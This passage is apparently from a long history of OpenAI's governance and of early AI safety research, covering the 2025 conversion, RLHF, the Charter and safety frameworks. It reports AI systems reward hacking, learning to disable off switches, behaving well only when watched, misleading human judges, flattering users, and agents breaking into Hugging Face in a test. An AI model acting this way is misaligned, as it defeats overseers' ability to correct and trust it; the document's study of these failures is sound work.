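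Giving employees shares in the capped-profit company had also weakened the board. If OpenAI had instead paid them in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, as Altman planned in 2015, they might still have backed him, but they would have had much less money at stake.

### The 2025 conversion

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI published the plan that December. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and give money to causes such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that it had to become more conventional to raise enough capital.

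The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the power to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the conversion on 28 October.

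The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors, can veto on safety |
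| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Perhaps 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

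Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and staff to at most $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received little under the old terms, but its 26% share would now bring it $208 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old terms, but would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. The conversion made the nonprofit richer in most futures, but the nonprofit gave up most of its claim in the one future the caps were meant for, in which AGI produces enormous wealth.

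### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sets out the conditions, and Delaware's are very similar. The main ones are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of share called Class N, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
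- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N shares.

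The committee's veto resembles the "second key" that Altman proposed to Musk in 2015, except that a state can now go to court if OpenAI takes the veto away. The veto also gives the committee far more power than Google's safety board ever had.

Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so if every share carries one vote, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine-tenths of all the other shares.

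A more serious problem is that the two boards had almost the same members. At the time of the conversion, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The other directors were therefore responsible for supervising themselves, and the attorneys general asked them to attend annual training on their conflicting duties. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board had tried to do so once, in November 2023, but the result supports his conclusion.

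### The mission in the tax filings

In February 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission on its latest tax return, and that every earlier return had included it. Willison's comparison of the returns differs slightly from Fortune's account.

| Tax year | Safety | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | Wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
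| 2021 | Will develop and responsibly deploy safe AI itself | Same |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds that its AI "safely benefits humanity" | Same |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

The word "safe" was there from the beginning, but "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Fortune was right that the 2024 return has no safety wording. Only a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity remains.

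There is good reason not to read too much into how OpenAI described itself in its annual tax filings. In five of them, it still said it was unconstrained by a need for financial return after it had set up a company to attract investors. The tax authority can take the description into account, but a charity can rewrite it every year without anyone's approval.

The certificate of incorporation matters more, because the directors have a legal duty to follow it. California's memorandum kept the mission in the Foundation's certificate and required the company to adopt the same mission. Delaware describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the conversion, goes too far when it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI removed safety from a description of the mission. That suggests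 a change in how OpenAI wants people to see it, but doesn't release the directors from any duty. In practice, the certificate binds the directors only if an attorney general is willing to sue.

### The first year of the new structure

The Foundation had a year to find a second director who would not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July 2026.

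That month OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but these agents did damage before any release. The committee may also review how OpenAI develops models, but its detailed powers are in a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* says it does. The company must, however, provide staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably asks for. California opened an investigation into the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

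The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by assets. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held in December. Nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares that it received only in October, so later years will be a fairer measure of its giving.

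In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, AP (2026) reported. Catherine Bracy, who had campaigned for California to intervene in the conversion, then asked the US financial regulator to look at the Class N shares. She points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board.

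This could be good for safety, because a Foundation with no money in the company would lose nothing by delaying a product. But *Not For Private Gain* warns that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their power over appointments mainly shields OpenAI's managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers to defend against a takeover bid from Musk.

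## Safety research at DeepMind and OpenAI in the 2010s

DeepMind and OpenAI needed their owners or investors to agree to any limits on their own power, but they could hire safety researchers without that agreement. By early 2017 each had a small safety team. Together the teams developed a way of training AI on people's judgements, which later helped make ChatGPT a success. People who fear AGI still disagree about whether that was a good thing.

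### Two small teams

When OpenAI opened in December 2015, hardly anyone worked full-time on AI safety. The main specialists were at MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute, and at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The Future of Life Institute had divided about $7 million, most of it from Musk, among 37 research projects that year. Much of the work was abstract. In a filmed conversation that Anthropic published, one of its founders recalls asking in about 2016 how to help and being told by some people that helping would require great skill in decision theory.

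DeepMind's safety team formed around Shane Legg, who had warned about AGI since before he co-founded the company. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he led its safety work while also hiring people and helping to decide what its 400 or so staff should do next. Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega joined the safety group, but Business Insider, writing at the time, couldn't establish when the group had started. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a former DeepMind board member, and Leike also held a post at Bostrom's institute.

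Dario Amodei started OpenAI's safety team after arriving from Google Brain in 2016. Paul Christiano worked at the lab from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Safety was a small part of the lab's work. Open Philanthropy's explanation of its grant to OpenAI (2017) noted that most of the work went into advancing AI. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support. As a board member, Holden Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage more work on alignment.

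The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI drew money and attention away from groups like MIRI by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was bigger than its recent grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, a leading lab would probably have far more influence than any group working only on risk. It also expected safety research to become more respectable if top AI researchers did it.

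### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Respectability was much of the point of the paper that introduced many machine-learning researchers to the subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, avoided speculation about superintelligence and wrote about accidents that could happen with the methods of the day. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

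- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone isn't.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
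- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Later in 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, both by then at OpenAI, described a real example of reward hacking. A program was supposed to learn to win a boat race in a video game, but its designers rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon forever, hitting three targets that kept reappearing, because this scored more than finishing the race.

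Anthropic's founders, who include Amodei and Olah, now describe *Concrete Problems* as partly a political project. One of them talked to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The team looked for problems that other scientists would accept as reasonable, and for credible authors from several institutions. The same founder thinks the choice of problems hasn't held up well, but that the list helped convince people there was something real to study. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and found that the technical definitions missed important parts of what had gone wrong.

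The AGI labs deserve only part of the credit for this paper. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, which had no AGI mission, and only John Schulman worked at OpenAI. But Amodei and his coauthor Christiano joined OpenAI within about a year, so the lab did attract people who wanted to work on the problems the paper listed.

### A robot that doesn't mind being stopped

DeepMind's first well-known safety paper, also from June 2016, was about off switches for AI. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who was also a research associate at MIRI (MIRI, *New paper safely interruptible agents*, 2016).

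*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should prefer carrying. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

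Their solution is to interrupt the robot by temporarily taking over its controls, so that the stop is recorded as the robot's own decision. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player, values an action partly by the best action available next, while a similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose the robot has gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, and the operator makes it stop. Q-learning still values the decision to go out at 10, because carrying a box was the best action available. Sarsa values it at 2, so repeated interruptions teach the robot to stay inside.

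Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions don't bias Q-learning in the long run and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. They also proved that designers could build this property into an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer can simulate. No such agent can exist in practice, but the proof provides a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine must resist shutdown.

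The proof assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward, which is often the harder problem. It also requires interruptions to fail sometimes during learning, because a robot that the operator always stops at the door never learns what is outside. The result also depends on the learning method. Policy gradients, the family of methods that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, learn from the actions a system actually takes, as Sarsa does, and lack the property unless modified.

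### Safety tests on a small grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and six colleagues at DeepMind turned eight safety problems into simple computer games. Besides interruption and side effects, the games covered the "absent supervisor" problem, in which an agent behaves well only when someone is watching. They compared this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

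Each game takes place on a grid of at most ten by ten squares and has two scores, a reward and a performance score. The agent sees the reward but not the performance score, which measures what the designers want, including safe behaviour. In the off-switch game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The direct path crosses a square where the agent is interrupted half the time and held until the game ends, after 100 steps. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

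If the direct path takes 6 steps and the detour takes 10, the direct path earns 44 points without an interruption and about −100 with one, for an average of −28. The detour disables the off switch and always earns 40, so an agent should take it to maximize its average reward. The performance score counts only games without an interruption, so the direct path scores 44 and the detour 40.

Leike and colleagues tested two strong learning programs, one of them an improved version of the Atari DQN. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward, but they unsurprisingly did badly on the hidden score, since neither could take it into account. A program could pass all eight tests and still be unsafe in the real world, but one that fails on a tiny grid is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. The games also made failures easy to reproduce. Researchers still use the gridworlds,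 and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits them with agents built on language models.

### Learning a goal from pairs of clips

For most tasks, unlike gridworlds, nobody can write down the score they really want. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, for example, but it is hard to write a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a practical way for a machine to learn a goal from people who can recognise it but not specify it.

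Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown did the work for OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg for DeepMind. OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as a dangerous rival, but the two labs' safety researchers got on well enough to plan more work together.

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a game or simulation and learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
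2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. They choose the better clip, call it a tie or say that they can't tell.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict reward, and its predictions train the agent.

The reward model gives each moment in a clip a number. Adding up the numbers gives the clip's total predicted reward, R. The method assumes that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total:

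$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger player wins. If the person chooses clip 2, training raises the model's numbers for clip 2 and lowers them for clip 1. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption lowers the prediction from 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%.

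For the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained several reward models on different samples of people's judgments about video clips of an agent's behavior. They then asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Choosing clips this way was supposed to save people's time, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing them at random.

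| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Lands upright and repeats |
| Simulated two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in *Enduro* | 1,300 | Mostly succeeds, but changes of scenery confuse it |
| Eight standard simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
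| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | From better than training on the score to failure |

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. When the team instead spent two hours writing a reward formula, the resulting backflip was much less elegant. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari game about $25.

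The Atari games were the seven that DeepMind had used in 2013. In *Enduro*, human feedback beat training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In *Qbert*, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including *Qbert* and *Breakout*, which is blunter than anything in the joint paper.

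Another failure was more relevant to safety. When people gave feedback only at the start of training on *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early play, so its predictions became unreliable once the agent began to play differently. Continued feedback throughout training largely solved this.

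In the other failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth. But the method always rewards what looks right to the person judging, and adding lines won't help when that person doesn't understand the task. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei cautioned that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

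### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models next, but a first attempt in 2017 went badly because the models were too weak. According to Anthropic's founders, training on human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI's safety team also studied how models improve with size, partly because good forecasts might make people take the dangers seriously. Other leaders at OpenAI had different reasons for wanting bigger models, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 were partly the work of people who saw themselves as doing safety research.

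In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings, much as one had from clips in 2017. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored highly with the reward model.

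People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented facts less often and was less toxic when asked to be respectful, though it showed no clear improvement on bias. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

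### Safer, or easier to sell?

In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A long argument followed in the comments, where his main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong.

A language model trained only to predict text may ignore a question or insult the person asking it, so few companies would offer one to customers. Habryka argued that RLHF removed this obstacle. He thought it was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, he took it as further evidence, because Bing seemed to have been trained with the next best method and he thought the result was commercially hopeless.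 If Habryka is right, people who feared AGI did some of the most commercially useful work on it, which left less time to make it safe.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and few people had realised how good language models already were. He thought imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with a reward model, seemed only modestly different, though the training method may not have been the only difference between them. He estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

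Christiano argued for RLHF on the grounds that researchers have to build a simple method before they can study its flaws. He thought few people would work on the problem of machines deceiving their judges until someone had trained a machine on judges' opinions. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, need the same components. Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would only have hidden how capable the models were, and progress would have come later and more suddenly.

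Much of the dispute is about what would have happened if safety researchers had not developed RLHF. Christiano thought others would eventually have developed it. One commenter replied that in that case the safety researchers had achieved nothing by doing it first. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. A company can profit from an earlier product immediately, whereas an earlier start on safety helps only if people use the time to solve the harder problems. Christiano's estimate of a few weeks may also be too low if ChatGPT's success drew many more companies and researchers into the field, an effect he admitted might matter more than the direct delay.

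In everyday use, RLHF clearly made AI both safer and easier to sell, since customers want an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't abuse them. But DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders were most afraid of systems that people can't reliably judge, and more recent evidence suggests that RLHF is weakest with those systems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. On difficult tasks, RLHF made the model more convincing but no more accurate, just as the robot hand had fooled its judges. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems.

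Flattery is another example. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that praised users for almost anything. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, calls such behaviour "social reward hacking". His work on it has influenced how Google trains Gemini, according to Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) ("As capital and politics compete for AI, who has the right to decide what it believes?"), a Chinese translation of a profile by Robert Baird.

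The two labs' other safety papers, such as DeepMind's work on interruptible robots and gridworlds, had no obvious commercial use, whereas every major AI company now trains its models on some form of feedback. The researchers also took the method with them when they changed jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind in 2019. OpenAI's *Organizational update* announced Amodei's departure in 2020, and he went on to co-found Anthropic. So far, the labs' safety research has probably done more to make AI saleable than to solve the problem that frightened their founders. When Christiano joined OpenAI's boards in September 2026, he said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

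### The harms that were already happening

Other critics think the AGI labs were worrying about the wrong dangers. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that labs use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

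Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test how well and how safely a system does the defined task it was built for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build narrower systems.

By the time the labs' safety teams were at work, researchers had good evidence that AI was already causing harm. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project at MIT tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* is specifically about unfairness, although one of them, distributional shift, fairly clearly covers a program trained on too few dark-skinned faces.

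One reply to the critics is that a small chance of human extinction matters more than a certain but limited harm. This argument persuades only people who think AGI is possible, and Huxiu sees disagreement about that as the root of the dispute. AI's progress since 2017 has made it much harder to dismiss AGI as fantasy. But the argument could justify ignoring almost any present harm, which is what the critics fear.

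Another reply is that people can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about the labs, where a researcher who spends a year on the off switch can't spend that year on bias.

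DeepMind did fund some work on present harms. In October 2017 it launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. The Verge Today's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017) reports that the unit had eight full-time staff, planned to grow to about 25 within a year, and would study bias and the economic effects of automation. The unit had links to both camps, since its six unpaid fellows included Bostrom and its academic partners included New York University's AI Now Institute, which studied present harms.

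DeepMind had its own reasons to care about ethics. Three months before it formed its ethics research group, Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. The group's job was to do research and to help "technologists put ethics into practice", according to International Business Times' *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics research group to explore AI challenges*. The group was not responsible for approving or stopping projects.

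Gabriel, who joined DeepMind that year, tried to bring the two camps together. In a 2020 paper he argued that alignment is a political problem as well as a technical one, because someone has to choose which values a machine should follow, and people in a free society disagree about values. In RLHF, for example, a reward model reduces people's judgements to a single number, and for InstructGPT most of those judgements came from about 40 contractors selected by OpenAI. In 2021 Gabriel and his colleagues warned that language models could spread bias and false information, and that people might trust them more than they should.

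## Written safety promises, from the OpenAI Charter to today's safety frameworks

Safety research is of little use if a lab won't wait for the results. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to give up the race to AGI under certain conditions. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, longer policies that set out the safeguards required when a model has dangerous abilities.

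In the Charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because it thought that advocacy alone would give it too little influence. That commitment comes straight after the promise to give up the race, and the two are hard to reconcile, because a lab that thinks it must lead to do any good will be slow to stop competing.

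### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

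The idea behind the clause is sound. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with how much each cares about winning. A lab that steps aside removes one team, and a lab willing to do so presumably cares less about winning. A leader that trusted its nearest rival to keep such a promise could spend an extra six months on testing without fear of losing its lead. But the leader would have to believe the promise, and OpenAI alone would judge when it applied.

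OpenAI didn't specify whose values a "value-aligned" project should share, or how much caution would make it "safety-conscious". A rival's most important safety tests are usually private, so OpenAI would have to judge from outside, and it would have a strong motive to find fault. It is hard to name a project that would have qualified even in 2018. DeepMind was the obvious candidate to build AGI first, but several of OpenAI's founders thought Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship.

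Whether a project is close to AGI depends on OpenAI's loose definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. For a time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft left that judgement to an independent panel, but the Charter provides for no such panel.

The two-year odds are a forecast, which nobody can check until it is too late to act on it. Experts also disagree widely, so OpenAI could nearly always find a respectable one who put the chance below half. Even if everyone agreed that the chance was above half, OpenAI would not be firmly committed to act, because it wrote only that such odds "might be" a typical trigger.

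The clause came closest to being tested in November 2023. Sutskever testified in 2025 that, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The merger did not happen, and the directors were trying to survive a crisis. There is no sign that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. But the episode shows that a board with full legal authority could consider handing OpenAI to a competitor.

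### Would the clause apply in late 2026?

Some forecasters now think AGI is close enough for the two-year condition to matter. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is now at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

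The group sharply shortened its forecasts again in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all the contributors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a harder standard than OpenAI's definition of AGI, and the end of 2027 is only about thirteen months away, while the end of 2028 is about two years away. On these forecasts, the chance that somebody meets OpenAI's definition by the end of 2028 is probably well over half.

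The clause is about a single project, though, while the forecasts cover the whole field. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and that three labs are equally likely to be first. If "success" means building AGI first, each lab has a chance of about 27%, and none meets the trigger of a better-than-even chance. A single rival would need more than five-eighths of the field's total chance to meet it. If "success" only means building AGI, whether first or not, three labs that are close together could each have better-than-even odds, and the clause would depend on which of them was ahead. OpenAI has never said publicly which reading it intended.

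The clause also requires nothing of OpenAI if OpenAI is ahead, and the Charter has no matching promise to slow down in that case. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Altman had recently said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the clause may never apply.

OpenAI used to promote the Charter clause in which it promised to step aside for a safer project. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The 2025 conversion removed the cap. In April 2026 Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the promise, because the new principles Altman had published left it out. That report overstated the change, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's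 website in September with the clause intact. However, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had said little about how it now regarded the obligation, and asked the company to explain in its first annual report on the mission how it would meet it.

The clause survives mainly because of state officials. Not For Private Gain's comparison of OpenAI's structures shows that a company outside the nonprofit's control would not have inherited the promise by default. As a condition of the conversion, Delaware required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). California asked for less. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

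A court could easily order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website, but would find it much harder to order the company to stop competing, because OpenAI left the details to agreements that don't exist yet. The memorandum also identifies the Charter by its web address, and changes to the Charter are not among the events that require 21 days' notice to the state. OpenAI could therefore try to rewrite the clause and argue that it was still publishing the Charter.

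If OpenAI's directors wanted to honour the clause, their legal position would depend on how they classified the decision. On safety and security issues they must consider only the mission, so they could stop competing even if shareholders lost a great deal of money. If the decision counted as ordinary business strategy, they would also have to consider shareholders' interests. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security".

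Competition law is another obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, and built their complaint from the companies' public statements. A company can decide alone to end a project, but the Charter anticipates an agreement between OpenAI and its rival, and American antitrust law is especially strict about competitors agreeing not to compete. Even if the suit fails, it gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to advise against using the clause.

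### Promises that depend on test results

In 2023 AI companies began to make a different kind of promise: if tests showed that a model had a certain dangerous ability, they would put certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would need strong protection against theft and misuse before its release.

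This is easier to apply than the Charter's clause because the developer tests its own model and doesn't have to guess how close a rival is to AGI. The developer also has options short of giving up. The idea's designers hoped that a public rule would push companies to build safeguards in time to avoid delaying a product.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table compares them as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

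| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A model passes a capability threshold, or tests can't rule it out | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model approaches a "critical capability level", for example in hacking or AI research |
| **Action** | Stronger security and limits on misuse, or a halt until they are ready | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan, with tighter security and controls on release |
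| **Who decides** | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by the board's safety committee | Internal Google councils |
| **If rivals are careless** | May lower its safeguards | May adjust its requirements | May make its own compliance depend on theirs |

At all three companies, people whose success depends on releasing models decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's safety committee is a partial exception, because its chair doesn't sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain cites his testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted.

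All three companies also allowed themselves to loosen their rules if rivals behaved badly. A reasonable argument for this is that if a reckless company has already released a model that helps people build weapons, keeping a similar model off the market does little for public safety and leaves the reckless company with the customers. But when every company's rules depend on its competitors' conduct, one company's lapse can lead the others to loosen their rules too. OpenAI tried to limit this danger by promising to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

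### The Seoul commitments

Governments turned the practice into something like an industry standard. Britain had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

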